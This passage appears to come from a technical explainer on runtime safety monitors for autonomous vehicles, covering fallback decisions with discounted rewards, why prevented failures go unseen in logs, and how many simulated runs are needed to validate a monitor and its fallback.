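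The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Slowing down may slightly reduce the immediate reward but lead to a state in which the robot has more options. The simple switching rule does not account for this later effect. The robot updates the probabilities from what it observes and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. The method does the most demanding calculations beforehand to save time during operation. Engineers still have to specify the states, actions and rewards, and a model with more uncertain probabilities needs more observations to estimate them.

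### Outcomes that nobody sees

After a successful switch, nobody knows whether the predicted failure would have happened. A car that slows down and passes a pedestrian safely may have avoided a collision, or the alarm may have been false.

This makes the records of a working monitor misleading. The monitor in the first section's table caught 90 of 100 failures and raised false alarms in 495 safe runs. Suppose its alarms had triggered a fallback that prevented all 90 failures. The log would contain 585 alarms, all in runs that ended safely, and ten failures without a timely alarm. From the log alone, every alarm would appear false and the monitor would appear to have missed every failure. If engineers retrained the behaviour model on these outcomes, it would learn that large raindrops are harmless, because the car slowed down each time it met one and the run ended safely.

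The problem is less serious for component failures, because people can still label the images recorded after the car slows down. But those images aren't the ones the car would have recorded at full speed, so they don't show whether there would have been a collision.

To learn about collisions, engineers can ignore some alarms at random in places where a failure would do little harm, such as a test track with soft obstacles. If they ignored 5% of alarms, the 10,000 runs in the example would reveal only four or five of the 90 failures that the fallback would otherwise have prevented. Observing 59 such failures would take about 130,000 runs. Ignoring every alarm would reduce this to about 6,600 runs, but the monitor would not protect the vehicle during the test.

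In a simulator, engineers can run each context with switching disabled and again with it enabled, keeping everything else the same. If they take a random sample of 59 failures from the runs without switching, and all 59 end safely when switching is enabled, they can be 95% confident that the monitor and fallback together prevent at least 95% of such failures. This test counts late alarms and ineffective fallbacks as well as failures the monitor misses.

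Engineers also have to repeat the safe runs, because an unnecessary switch can cause a failure. To show at 95% confidence that this happens in at most 0.5% of false alarms, they need 598 false alarms in a row without a failure. If 5% of safe runs have a false alarm, they will need about 12,000 safe runs, which would take 24 hours at the speed of Langford's simulated drives.
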